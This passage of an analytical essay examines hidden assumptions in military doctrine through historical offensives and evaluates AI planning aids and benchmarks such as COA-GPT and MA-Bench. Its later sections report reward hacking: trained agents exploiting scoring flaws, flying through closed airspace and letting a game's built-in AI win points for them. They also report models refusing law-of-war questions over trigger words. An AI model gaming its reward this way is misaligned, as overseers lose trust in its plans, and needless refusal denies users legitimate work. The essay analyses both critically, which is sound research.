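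The lack of warning made all this worse. The reserves had to rush to the front with their tanks ahead of their artillery, and the air force had to support the ground troops before it had dealt with the anti-aircraft missiles. It had lost thirty aircraft after 27 hours. With two days' notice, the air force might have met the doctrine's second condition, but the first would still have been false.

### Changing the method within a week

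On 9 October Elazar suspended attacks in the Sinai for at least a day. Five days later the Egyptians, under pressure from Syria, left the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles and attacked eastwards. Israeli tanks met them from prepared positions and destroyed about 250 Egyptian tanks. This suggests that a new method worked with the old means, but the comparison with the earlier attacks is loose because defending is easier than attacking, and some Israeli units had just received the TOW, an American guided anti-tank missile.

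The crossing of the canal on the night of 15 October is a better test. *Crossing under Fire* (Jennings 2023) reports that the front command had learned from the early attacks and gave Sharon's division a paratroop brigade and twelve battalions of guns and rockets. The army was mostly combining its existing arms in a new way. Paratroopers crossed first, in rubber boats. Tanks followed on rafts and raided the anti-aircraft sites on the far bank, and these raids began to reopen the airspace to Israeli aircraft.

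The Israelis kept some old habits under the new organisation. That same night one of Sharon's brigades attacked dug-in Egyptians at the Chinese Farm, again without enough infantry. Jennings counts 70 of its 97 tanks damaged or destroyed, while Gawrych gives a loss of 56. The Israelis who crossed the canal also faced thinner defences than Adan's crews had, because Egypt had sent its armoured reserve to the other side and lost a large part of it on the 14th. The answer to the fourth question is therefore a qualified yes. The tank doctrine was a main cause of the October losses, but not the only one.

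Colonel Meir Finkel, a former Israeli armoured commander who went on to run the ground forces' doctrine department, has studied how armies get over such surprises. Marcus (2014), in *On Flexibility*, a review of Finkel's book of that name, sets out the scale he uses:

- full recovery, in which the army devises a response that challenges the enemy in turn,
- neutralising the damage without such a response,
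- reducing the damage without stopping it,
- failure to reduce it at all.

Finkel counts Israel's response to the anti-tank weapons as a successful recovery. Its armoured commanders had few kinds of weapon to choose from but changed their tactics fairly quickly, which he attributes to an informal army in which junior leaders improvised. He counts the French in 1940 and the Soviets in Afghanistan as failures. Rigid Soviet doctrine and a rigid chain of command kept soldiers from acting on what they saw. He has more faith in building a force that can recover from a surprise than in predicting the next one.

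His argument matters for planning aids because Israeli officers changed their method within days, long before anyone could have written and approved a new manual. An aid that drew its plans from the approved manual would still have been proposing tank charges on 9 and 10 October.

### Ukraine's offensive of 2023

In the summer of 2023 Ukraine tried to break through the Russian lines in its south and cut the land route to Crimea. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) give the fullest public account in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They worked with the Ukrainian General Staff and say that the report is not impartial.

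The original concept used twelve brigades. Three would pin down Russian troops in the east. Three armoured brigades would breach the defences, three mechanised brigades would pass through them to Tokmak, a town behind the Russian lines, and the last three would drive south towards Melitopol. The plan depended on speed, because a fast attack would meet only the Russian troops already in place.

| | Original concept | What happened |
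|---|---|---|
| Force | Twelve armoured and mechanised brigades | Only a couple of brigades properly equipped to attack; the largest attacks used a battalion |
| Width of attack | 30 km | 30 km, later narrowed to 10 km |
| Time | Tokmak isolated within seven days | No breakthrough by October |
| Opposition | Six regiments | Russia could use all 105,000 troops in the sector |

Ukraine's partners took months to agree on what equipment to give, and much of it came late. The new brigades consisted mostly of recruits with five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training together, while experienced soldiers held the line elsewhere. When planners saw that they lacked the force the concept required, they kept the objective and hoped instead that a violent first blow would break Russian morale, as they believed had happened near Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues argue that the Russians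 collapsed at Kharkiv because they had too few troops there. By June 2023, Russia had more than twice as many troops in Ukraine as it had at the time of that collapse.

The first assault began in daylight, about three hours after the opening bombardment. Companies of armoured vehicles entered narrow lanes that engineers had blown through the minefields, but the lanes often stopped short of the far side. Russian missiles hit the leading vehicle, the ones behind struck mines as they tried to turn or go round it, and artillery destroyed the rest of the group. The leading corps had ten demining vehicles, and the Russians aimed at those first.

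On the first question, Ukraine did not carry out the doctrine, because it had far fewer demining vehicles than the doctrinal minimum. Wargames before the offensive had indicated that minefields and Russian helicopters would be serious dangers, but Ukraine's partners were still delivering demining vehicles in August, and crews weren't ready to use those vehicles until October. The French had neglected a similar warning from their 1938 exercise.

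### What existing doctrine did not cover

Conditions had also changed since the 1980s, when the US Army set out the method that Western forces still largely use to breach defences. Watling and colleagues list several problems in Ukraine for which that doctrine has no good solution.

Minefields are the easiest to quantify. RUSI's *Stormbreak*, written during the offensive, found that Russian doctrine assumed minefields 120 metres deep, but that Russian troops were now trying to make them 500 metres deep. If one explosive line clears a lane 100 metres long, a company needs two lines to cross a 120-metre field and five to cross a 500-metre one, under enemy fire throughout.

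Both sides also used drones to watch the front and the areas behind it constantly. This helped the defender more, since an attacker has to come into the open and move. Once the Ukrainians had opened a lane, every supply truck and ambulance had to use it, so Russian drone crews knew where to wait.

Breaching vehicles suffered most from this. In the established method, tanks stand behind the engineers and shoot at anyone who fires on them, which deters most of the enemy from firing. The method depends on a hidden assumption, usually true thirty years ago, that the shooter is visible. But a drone operator or an artillery crew can attack from behind a hill, try again after a miss, and pick out the one vehicle that the whole company needs. Watling and colleagues call the idea of covering the engineers in this way "deeply flawed" under modern conditions.

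### A sound concept that nobody carried out

The same report therefore contains two findings that are in tension. It finds that the concept was sound and failed because Ukraine and its partners did not carry it out, but also that the doctrine for this kind of attack left out conditions the attackers faced.

Both claims can be true, since one concerns the campaign and the other the fighting at the minefields. But they are more closely linked than the report suggests. Ukraine would have faced only six regiments if it had moved fast, and to do that, its breaching vehicles had to survive and get the force through the minefields quickly. Watling and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough to Tokmak was possible "had this concentration of forces and tempo been achieved". This conclusion assumes the speed that the mines and drones put in doubt.

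The Russian lines were about 30 kilometres deep, so breaching them in seven days required advancing a little over four kilometres a day. The carefully planned small attacks that RUSI described in *Stormbreak* gained 700 to 1,200 metres every five days. At that rate, 30 kilometres would take between four and seven months. Twelve full brigades with trained crews would surely have gone faster than the force Ukraine had, but nobody knows whether they would have gone around twenty times faster.

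The source's partiality matters here because its partners in the work were on the staff that had planned the offensive, and a verdict of "sound but under-resourced" suits them. But the report does not excuse the planners entirely, since it also criticises them for spreading Ukrainian forces and for optimism about Russian morale.

Ukraine changed its method after the first failures. Commanders brought in experienced infantry who attacked on foot in small groups. In one action, 15 of them drove 88 Russians out of a position. These attacks took ground with few casualties but never produced a breakthrough, and they were so slow that the Russians had time to prepare again each time. The soldiers were also better than the recruits in the first assaults, so both the troops and the method had changed.

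The offensive is weak evidence that doctrine caused the failure, because nobody tried the doctrine at full strength. It is much better evidence that several conditions the doctrine assumes are now often false. That is reason enough for someone building or buying a planning aid to add rows to the assumption table. An aid that proposes a standard breach should have to state how deep the minefield is and who can see the engineers.

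### The danger of studying only failures

France in 1940, Israel on 8 October 1973 and Ukraine in 2023 are all well known because they went badly. Anyone who searches a defeat for a false assumption will find one, since every plan has a few. Finding one tells us little until we know how often false assumptions turn up in plans that worked.

An invented example makes the point. An inquiry examines 30 failed operations and finds a false hidden assumption in 24 of them. That sounds damning. But the 30 failures came out of 100 operations, and the other 70 could look like either of these:

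| | Operations with a false assumption | Of these, failed | Operations without one | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Second possibility | 30 | 24 (80%) | 70 | 6 (9%) |

False assumptions made no difference to the likelihood of failure in the first row, but made failure about nine times as likely in the second. The inquiry's file of 30 failures is the same in both rows.

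Finkel avoided part of this problem because his seven cases include four recoveries and three failures, which he could compare. All seven began with a surprise, though, so we can't use them to estimate how often an army's doctrine fails.

Some useful cases are hard to find because commanders avoided a disaster, so a study of disasters would leave them out. In the autumn of 2023 Ukrainian marines crossed the Dnipro at Krynky, and for about three days commanders had a chance to send a large force after them. They held back because the staff checked whether such a force could be kept supplied across a river that the Russians watched and shelled, and found that it could not. Watling and colleagues write that doctrine does not yet explain how to protect a crossing under those conditions.

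An army can also fail by abandoning a method that works. In 1973, Egypt's infantry and missiles were winning while they stayed near the canal. Senior Egyptian officers argued against advancing beyond the missile cover, but Sadat overruled them for political reasons, and the Egyptians were defeated on 14 October. A planning aid tuned on a collection of cases in which armies clung to doctrine for too long would not be trained on this one, and might learn to abandon sound rules.

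Successes can show what a doctrine depends on. The Western method of breaching worked against Iraq in 1991, and Azerbaijan succeeded with much the same method in 2020 against an Armenian force that had barely modernised since the 1980s. Comparing those victories with Ukraine in 2023 suggests which conditions matter. Israel could have learned from its own success in 1967, when its air force destroyed the Arab air forces on the first day, before its tanks made their famous advance. A study of how much that advance depended on the first hours of air attacks could have identified air control as the most important condition.

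## How doctrine is built into an AI planning aid

Developers can put doctrine into a planning aid in four ways. They can write it into the instructions that a language model receives with every request, have software look up passages from the manuals when someone asks a question, train the model further on the manuals, or encode the rules as numbers in a simulator or scoring function. Many aids combine these methods. The convoy rule from the supply mission leaves out a condition it depends on, that the enemy can strike only from close to the road. The condition would be missing whichever method developers used, but a user could notice and fix the omission much more easily with some methods than with others.

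### Prompts, searches, training and scores

In the simplest design, developers paste a doctrinal rule into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. An officer with access to the prompt can compare it with the manual to see whether the developers left anything out. If the manual itself omits a condition for applying the rule, the comparison will not reveal the omission. The model also learned some doctrine in its ordinary training, and that doctrine does not appear in the prompt.

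Retrieval suits planning aids that must draw on a whole library of manuals. Software splits the manuals into passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the passages closest to the user's question to the prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that the language model plays no part in choosing the passages. Users can check the answer against them. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an aid of this kind for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. The aid cites its sources in its answers. Its software finds the twenty closest passages, rescores them with a slower, more exact method, and gives the model at most five. These total about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), from manuals that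 can run to hundreds of pages.

The software ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, so it can miss relevant ones. An officer who asks how to protect a supply convoy will get five passages about convoys. If the force has a separate bulletin on explosive drones that never mentions convoys, the bulletin may rank too low to be included. The officer sees five correct citations and has no way of knowing what the search left out.

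Users can also add assumptions to the Brazilian aid. When an analyst rejects an answer and writes a comment, the software adds the comment to later prompts as a standing rule, with up to fifteen rules in force at a time. In testing, one reviewer asked for numbered lists, which is harmless, but the software would just as easily add "Always give a convoy six escorts" without anyone having approved it as doctrine.

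Further training changes the model itself. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, trained a small general-purpose model on about 107 million tokens of US military publications. They then trained it on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and defence news, and finally on some 19,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question. The better answer in each pair rests on a source text, while the worse one has gaps, overgeneralises or strays from the source. This is a sensible defence against invented facts, but a condition that no publication mentions will hardly ever appear in an answer built from publications. Some of the questions ask about conditions and exceptions, so the model is trained on those that doctrine writers included. A user of such a model sees only its answers, with no passage to check.

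The last option is to turn doctrine into points. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype for small-unit leaders. It starts from the doctrinal task "attack to destroy", which requires a leader to make an enemy force ineffective. A software agent then learns by trial and error in a simulated village which movements score best. The agent gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and another 0.45 for each enemy death. It loses 0.50 for each friendly death and 5 if the whole friendly squad is lost.

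Both squads have about ten soldiers. Suppose nine friendly soldiers die while killing all ten of the enemy. The score is 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, whereas a run that ends without a fight scores about zero. The points therefore favour an attack with one survivor over no attack, which makes sense only if the squad isn't needed afterwards. A sergeant would notice this at once in the table of points, but he is more likely to be looking at a recommended route on a map. The simulator adds other assumptions. Squads move in preset formations, and the prototype has no drones, artillery or reconnaissance, so the agent can't learn to use them or guard against them.

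| Where the doctrine is | What a user can check | What the user can't see | How to add a missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every sentence of doctrine in it | Doctrine the model absorbed in training | Write another sentence |
| Retrieved passages | The passages and their sources | Passages that ranked too low | Add a document and confirm that the search finds it |
| Further training | The answers | Which texts shaped an answer | Train again, or use the prompt |
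| Simulator or score | The rules and points, if the developers share them | Plans that scored badly | Change the simulator or the points and search again |

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planning aid from the US Army Research Laboratory and includes its full prompt. The aid ran on versions of GPT-4 that are now long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Its design is still worth studying because outsiders can see exactly what doctrine it was given.

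The prompt contained very little doctrine. Five sentences named six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks, without explaining when to use any of them. One sentence added that commanders use the forms of manoeuvre to orient on "the enemy, not terrain". Commanders can follow that advice only if they know where the enemy is, which was true throughout the test because the prompt also listed the type and coordinates of every enemy unit. The answer template added a little more doctrine by requiring the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others.

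The test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, runs on a modified map of the commercial strategy game *StarCraft II*. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, must cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy ground units drive to fixed positions at the crossings and fire at whatever comes into range. An enemy aviation unit repeatedly flies the same patrol.

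Planning went as follows:

1. An officer supplied the mission, the terrain and the list of units, in some trials with a map image.
2. The model wrote a plan with a name, a short rationale and a single order for each friendly unit, either to attack towards a point or to engage a particular enemy.
3. The officer looked at the plan as arrows on a map and commented, and the model rewrote it.
4. Once the officer approved the plan, the simulator ran it and counted points and losses.

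The model never received the simulation results, so feedback on its proposals ended before anyone saw how a plan performed. Goecks and Waytowich also fixed the officer's comments in advance, so a person made the tactical decisions in them. The first comment sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The next sent only the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground force between the two enemy artillery units.

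Each version of the aid produced five plans, and the simulator ran each plan ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems trained on this scenario by trial and error. The best of those needed 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. Scores rose with comments, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who steered the units in real time. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because each unit got one order at the start and kept to it.

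The scoring gave those losses too little weight. A plan gained 10 points when a friendly unit crossed a bridge and 10 when it destroyed an enemy, and lost 10 when the unit itself was destroyed. A unit could therefore cross, destroy one enemy and be lost, and the plan would still gain 10 points overall.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares this scoring with the body counts that American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. He objects that the system treats every unit's location as known, values all losses equally and leaves out friction, meaning the accidents and confusion of war. His criticism is sound, although these flaws do not harm the aid's performance against an enemy that stays at the bridges. Goecks and Waytowich list a less predictable enemy as future work.

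Gallitelli also believes that doctrine in the prompt makes the plans follow standard principles and reduces reliance on the planners' own training. The experiment does not support this, because it did not test the aid without the five sentences. The fifty runs per version came from five plans run ten times each. The game is mostly deterministic, so runs of the same plan are nearly identical, and each result effectively rests on five plans.

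### Rewarding agreement with doctrine

Two designs from 2026 build in far more doctrine than COA-GPT did. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean system whose AI components follow the steps of doctrinal planning, from the study of enemy and terrain through mission analysis to the choice of a plan. One reason they give is that commanders have to justify their decisions, which is hard with software that goes straight from raw data to an answer. In their design, a staff can inspect the output of each step.

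However, the system predicts what the enemy is likely to do and then plans against that prediction, which assumes the prediction is right. The three researchers warn that a wrong prediction can ruin the manoeuvre plan. General Gamelin's plan failed this way in 1940. A software component that receives one predicted enemy plan as fact is even less likely to allow for another.

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, go further and make agreement with doctrine part of what the model learns to aim for. During training the model pays a penalty:

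*penalty = 0.15 × distance between the model's output and stored doctrinal principles*

The penalty is based on the distance between lists of numbers that represent meaning, as in retrieval. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of this penalty and its other errors.

If, to use invented distances, the supply mission's single convoy is at distance 1 from doctrine and the four small groups are at distance 3, their penalties are 0.15 and 0.45. The four groups then have to score more than 0.30 higher on everything else that training measures. That margin is useful against raiders with rifles because it filters out strange ideas. It stays at 0.30 when the raiders have drones and the four groups are the better plan, because the formula includes the plan and the doctrine but has no term for the situation.

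A later stage of training could correct this. Senior officers compared 12,340 pairs of plans, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. Officers can take drones into account, but they judged quality and adherence to doctrine together. The model would therefore learn when to depart from doctrine only if the pairs included cases where doctrine fails and the officers chose the departure. Imanov and colleagues report that this stage raised doctrinal consistency from 84 to 91 percent, but that alone does not establish that the plans became more adequate. The paper's figures also need caution, and it is better evidence of what developers want to build than of how well the model works. It gives a training collection of 2 billion tokens but says the model processed about 2 trillion, which would mean a thousand passes through the same text.

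There are still good reasons to reward conformity. When a language model departs from doctrine, it has most likely made a mistake, and some doctrine restates the laws of war, which no planner should break to save time. Developers could keep a fixed penalty for breaking those laws and use the assumption table to make the tactical penalties conditional. The penalty for splitting a convoy, for example, would apply only until someone reports drones that can reach the road. This works only for conditions that somebody has listed, so the penalty would still apply when an unlisted condition makes the doctrine unsuitable.

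### Searching without doctrine

Another approach gives the software a simulator and a score but no manual, and lets it find out what works. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) tried this with air strikes in the wargame simulator *Command: Modern Operations*, in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. Their learning programs built each plan from six choices, including the route, the weapons and whether to attack the air defences first. These choices allowed 8,640 possible plans, and each program had 8,000 practice missions across five scenarios.

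For comparison, the researchers tested a fixed rule that attacks the air defences first, takes the open high-altitude route that keeps farthest from them, releases weapons from long range and never turns back. They labelled it "Doctrinal", though it isn't the doctrine of any real force. Against an air base with older defences, it broke no safety limit in 200 missions. Against a modern air-defence battalion, it lost crewed aircraft in 194 of 200. The battalion could hit aircraft 148 kilometres away, but the attackers' glide bombs had a range of only 111 kilometres. Releasing weapons from long range keeps aircraft out of danger only if the weapons outrange the defence, and the rule doesn't include that condition.

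A program with no safety limits found a way round this in two of its three training runs. It sent the aircraft in low along the leftmost route, skipped the attack on the defences and released the bombs. It lost no crewed aircraft in the 200 test missions for each of those runs. In the remaining run, it sent them along the same route at high altitude and lost aircraft in 192 of 200 test missions.

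Pilots have long known to fly low to avoid radar, so the plan was new only in comparison with the rule. Its safety also depends on the defence, which in the simulation consisted of three missile systems and no infantry with shoulder-fired missiles, a standard danger to low-flying aircraft. By leaving out that danger, the simulator introduced a new hidden assumption in place of the one the program had dropped.

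The trained program also ignored a rule that should have stayed, the ban on entering closed airspace. The score gave points for destroying targets and bringing aircraft home but took none away for entering closed airspace. In one scenario, all three trained versions flew through closed airspace on every test mission, 600 in all. Another program, which was barred from planning strike routes through closed airspace, scored only about 0.035 lower, out of roughly 0.7.

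Safety limits during practice could also keep the researchers' own program from finding the low-level attack. After each violation, the program cut back its experiments in that scenario for about twenty missions. It found the attack in only one run of three and otherwise learned to stay at home. Bagci and colleagues point out that a record of violations alone can't show whether the program failed to find a safe plan or none exists. Simulated crashes use only computer time, so a force that wants new ideas could let the program fail freely in practice and apply the limits to the finished plan.

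Programs that search for points will also exploit flaws in the software. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents trained to command armies in *StarCraft II* that learned to run outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their army and won the points for them. Corbett's points table has a similar flaw. A step towards the enemy earns 0.002 points and a step away loses only 0.0008, so an agent could in principle collect points by walking back and forth.

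The US defence research agency DARPA deliberately sought such behaviour. Its Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020 and described in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), used AI to find imbalances and exploitable rules in war games, in the hope of discovering strategies that commanders might overlook. But a plan that exploits a flaw in the game can score the same as one that reveals something true about war, so people who know how the simulator works and people who know the real weapons have to examine each surprising plan.

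### Can a model reason without precedent?

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, doubt that generative AI can help in situations that doctrine does not cover. They argue that it only extends patterns from its training data, while command requires "abductive" reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about problems without precedent. If they are right, a language model is the wrong tool for novel scenarios, no matter how developers supply the doctrine.

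Wilcox and Metcalf's main evidence is an exercise on 1 July 2025. Army officers on a basic course for strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack, with help from Donovan, a language-model system made by Scale AI. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model's output didn't either. The facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, conclude that the model failed to prompt the group to consider something important because nothing in the material it was given pointed to it.

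The exercise is a poor example of reasoning without precedent, because analysts have written about China and Taiwan for decades. A system that only repeated common patterns ought to have brought Taiwan up. The students left it out too, and nobody takes that as proof that people can't reason abductively. The exercise does show an omission, and other evidence suggests that omissions are common. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) found in *MA-Bench* that models did much better on stated facts than on judgments they had to infer, and that six in ten failures were omissions. This matters a great deal for hidden assumptions, because the staff needs someone to mention what the documents leave out.

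The broader claim, that AI can't produce anything without a precedent, no longer holds, given two mathematical results that no training text contained. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. Two days later, OpenAI released papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

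*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes a humbler example, an agent that learned a simple online strategy game by playing against itself. It manoeuvred in ways that even the top players hadn't shown, but it also sometimes got stuck in dead ends between mountains or went on capturing castles without reacting to an attack. Wilcox and Metcalf anticipate this kind of example and answer that self-play is only as good as the data behind the simulation. That is a fair answer for war, as the missing shoulder-fired missiles illustrate.

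A more important difference between mathematics and planning is that a computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can try many unlikely ideas and keep the one that works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Most of a military plan is open-ended, because nobody can verify in advance how a government will react to a cyberattack or whether a frightened gun crew will stay at its guns. The new proofs therefore show that models can go beyond precedent, but they are weak evidence that a model will do so reliably for a military staff.

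Some parts of a plan can be checked, though, sometimes including its hidden assumptions. Once someone asks whether a glide bomb outranges a missile battery, software can answer every time by comparing two numbers. The hard part is thinking to ask, which both the model and the students failed to do in the Taiwan scenario. Wilcox and Metcalf write that no amount of prompting will produce unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they don't report asking Donovan what the scenario had left out. Another class could repeat the exercise and add that question.

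## Choosing which planning tasks to give the aid

A staff doesn't have to use an aid for all of its work. Software that is good at reading a long order may be bad at writing up a decision the commander has already made, or at thinking of a way through a gorge. Researchers have published measurements of how well software does some of these jobs. For others, almost the only evidence is the opinions of officers who have tried using it.

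The most detailed figures concern mission analysis and come from MA-Bench, a test that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026. Most of these researchers work for Scale AI, which makes Donovan, the system in the Taiwan exercise, so they have a commercial interest in how armed forces judge planning software. But they have released the scenarios, the marking scheme and every graded answer, so others can check the results.

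### How MA-Bench grades a mission analysis

Each of the ten scenarios gives a language model the papers a joint staff might receive at the start of a crisis, such as the order from higher headquarters, an intelligence summary, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Each packet has ten to twelve documents, and the longest is about 243,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Planning experts invented the crises but set them in real countries. In one, Gulf Guardian, the Cuban government is accused of killing civilians, Russia and China have vetoed a UN force to protect them, and the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, as in a real headquarters.

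The model must write a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings, including tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and the information the commander needs before deciding. Software cuts off any text past the word limit before grading.

The experts also wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for grading the briefs, between 74 and 170 per scenario. For 400 of them, the answer appears outright in one document, as the no-fly zone does. Another 406 require the reader to combine several facts. The remaining 451 call for judgments that the packet doesn't state. In Gulf Guardian, for example, the staff has orders to prepare plans for regime change but not to carry them out. A good brief should point out that this conflicts with a mission to protect civilians, and that the staff has to keep the two apart.

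Another language model, GPT-5.6, marks each brief. It is given the items and the right answers but not the packet. To check its marking, four trained planners marked a sample of 190 items, and where most of them agreed, the model's mark matched theirs 78 percent of the time. The planners often disagreed with one another too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.43 between pairs of planners and 0.40 between the model and the planners. Mission analysis is partly a matter of opinion, so even an excellent brief would probably fall short of full marks.

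### Scoring a small brief

Most items are requirements, things a sound brief should contain. A requirement weighs 9 if missing it breaks the analysis, 5 if missing it seriously weakens the analysis, and 2 if it is only a useful detail. The other items are wrong moves, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, and each costs 5 or 9. The score is then

*score = (weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) ÷ total weight of requirements*

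A perfect brief scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. A brief whose wrong moves outweigh the requirements it meets scores below zero.

Here is an invented marking scheme for the supply mission, with the result for an invented brief.

| Item | How a reader reaches it | Weight | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stores must arrive within 72 hours | Stated | 9 | Met |
| No artillery fire near the villages | Stated | 5 | Met |
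| Forty trucks carry exactly 240 tonnes, so there is no spare truck | Combined | 5 | Met |
| The raiders' drones can reach the whole column | Inferred | 9 | Missed |
| Wrong move: gives thirty raiders as a confirmed number | | −5 | Made |

The requirements' weights total 28, so the score is (9 + 5 + 5 − 5) ÷ 28 = 0.50. Calling the thirty raiders an estimate would raise it to 0.68. Mentioning the drones without correcting the error about the raiders would raise it to 0.82.

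If the expert who wrote the marking scheme had worked from a manual that didn't cover drones and left that requirement out, the total weight would fall to 19 and the same brief would score 14 ÷ 19 = 0.74. The score would rise by nearly half only because the marking scheme would have the same gap as the brief.

MA-Bench is vulnerable to this problem because its experts based the requirements on joint doctrine and the packets. They would probably have included drones if an intelligence summary mentioned them. But if a doctrine depends on a condition missing from both the manual and the packet, a brief can score 1 and still lead to a plan that fails. MA-Bench mostly measures conformity, along with careful reading, rather than adequacy.

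### Facts, inferences and omissions

The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, with a weighted score of 0.57. The weakest, Gemma 4 31B, got 38 percent right, with a weighted score of 0.30. The gap between these two is real, but ten scenarios are too few to rank models with similar scores.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of sixteen of the models. Together, the models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer appears in one document, 49 percent of those that combine several facts, and 33 percent of those that call for inference. All sixteen showed the same decline. They did best on the limits of the operation, at 72 percent, compared with 42 percent on assumptions and a low of 31 percent on the information a commander will need before deciding.

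Recognizing the danger from the raiders' drones would fall under inference. A packet might mention the drones in one document and the convoy rule in another, but the conclusion that the rule no longer works would appear in neither. The models missed two-thirds of the inferences that MA-Bench's experts wanted.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the marker's comments to classify the unmet requirements. Six in ten were omissions and under 2 percent were wrong or unsupported statements, while the researchers could not classify 28 percent. In Gulf Guardian, one document names seven governments that had offered help or were willing to receive refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the right paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer checking the citations would find nothing wrong, but the staff would still not know which embassies to call. A staff can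 catch an omission only by comparing the brief with a list that someone else made.

The briefs also contained an average of three to five of the listed wrong moves each, depending on the model. In the section on known facts, the models made a wrong move in 44 percent of the cases where one was possible. The planners and the marking model agreed least about wrong moves, so these counts are less certain than the others.

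The word limit accounted for some of the omissions. Each scenario has about 126 items, so a 3,000-word brief has room for some 24 words on each. When the researchers lifted the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Some omissions from the short briefs therefore reflected poor selection rather than missing knowledge. A staff could ask the aid for a long list of facts and choose for itself what goes into the short brief. Letting the models reason for longer changed scores by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered them.

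Content filters caused a different kind of omission. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs mid-sentence, all in two scenarios. A buyer can find such a fault before fielding the aid by testing it on the crises the force expects to face.

### How people compare

MA-Bench has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a good staff would get 90 percent of the items right or 50 percent. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues spent their experts' time on the marking scheme instead.

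*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a small experiment at the US Army's staff college that gives a rough comparison of mission analysis with and without AI. Fourteen students analysed a mission by hand in about five hours, or about 70 hours of labour. Two others set up several AI agents on a Palantir platform and produced a parallel brief in two hours, including an hour of setup, or four hours of labour. Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent if they left out slides that depend on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. They thought the agents stated the problem and the mission more clearly than the students did.

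The AI brief had no risk assessment, which was attributed to a gap in the instructions. Better instructions may not be enough, though, because the models in MA-Bench were asked to include risks and still met only 46 percent of the risk requirements.

One comparison between students can't establish much, and the agents ran on GPT-4.1-class models, which are now old. The rating also took the human brief as the standard, so an aid that flagged a danger all fourteen students had missed would have received no credit for it.

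### Rules of law and ethics

Planners also need to know the rules that bind them. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions taken from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and official ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 percent. Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about a third right. Many of the models were small or already old, so current ones may well do better.

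One ARMOR question concerns an attack on an important target that would probably kill fifteen civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A planner has to know this rule, but it is harder to judge whether fifteen deaths are excessive in a particular case. It is also harder to notice that a proposed route raises the question at all, because orders rarely state the issue as ARMOR's questions do.

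Some models refused to answer a few questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. An aid can help a staff find the relevant rule, but a military lawyer should read the plan as well as the aid's answer.

### Drafting orders

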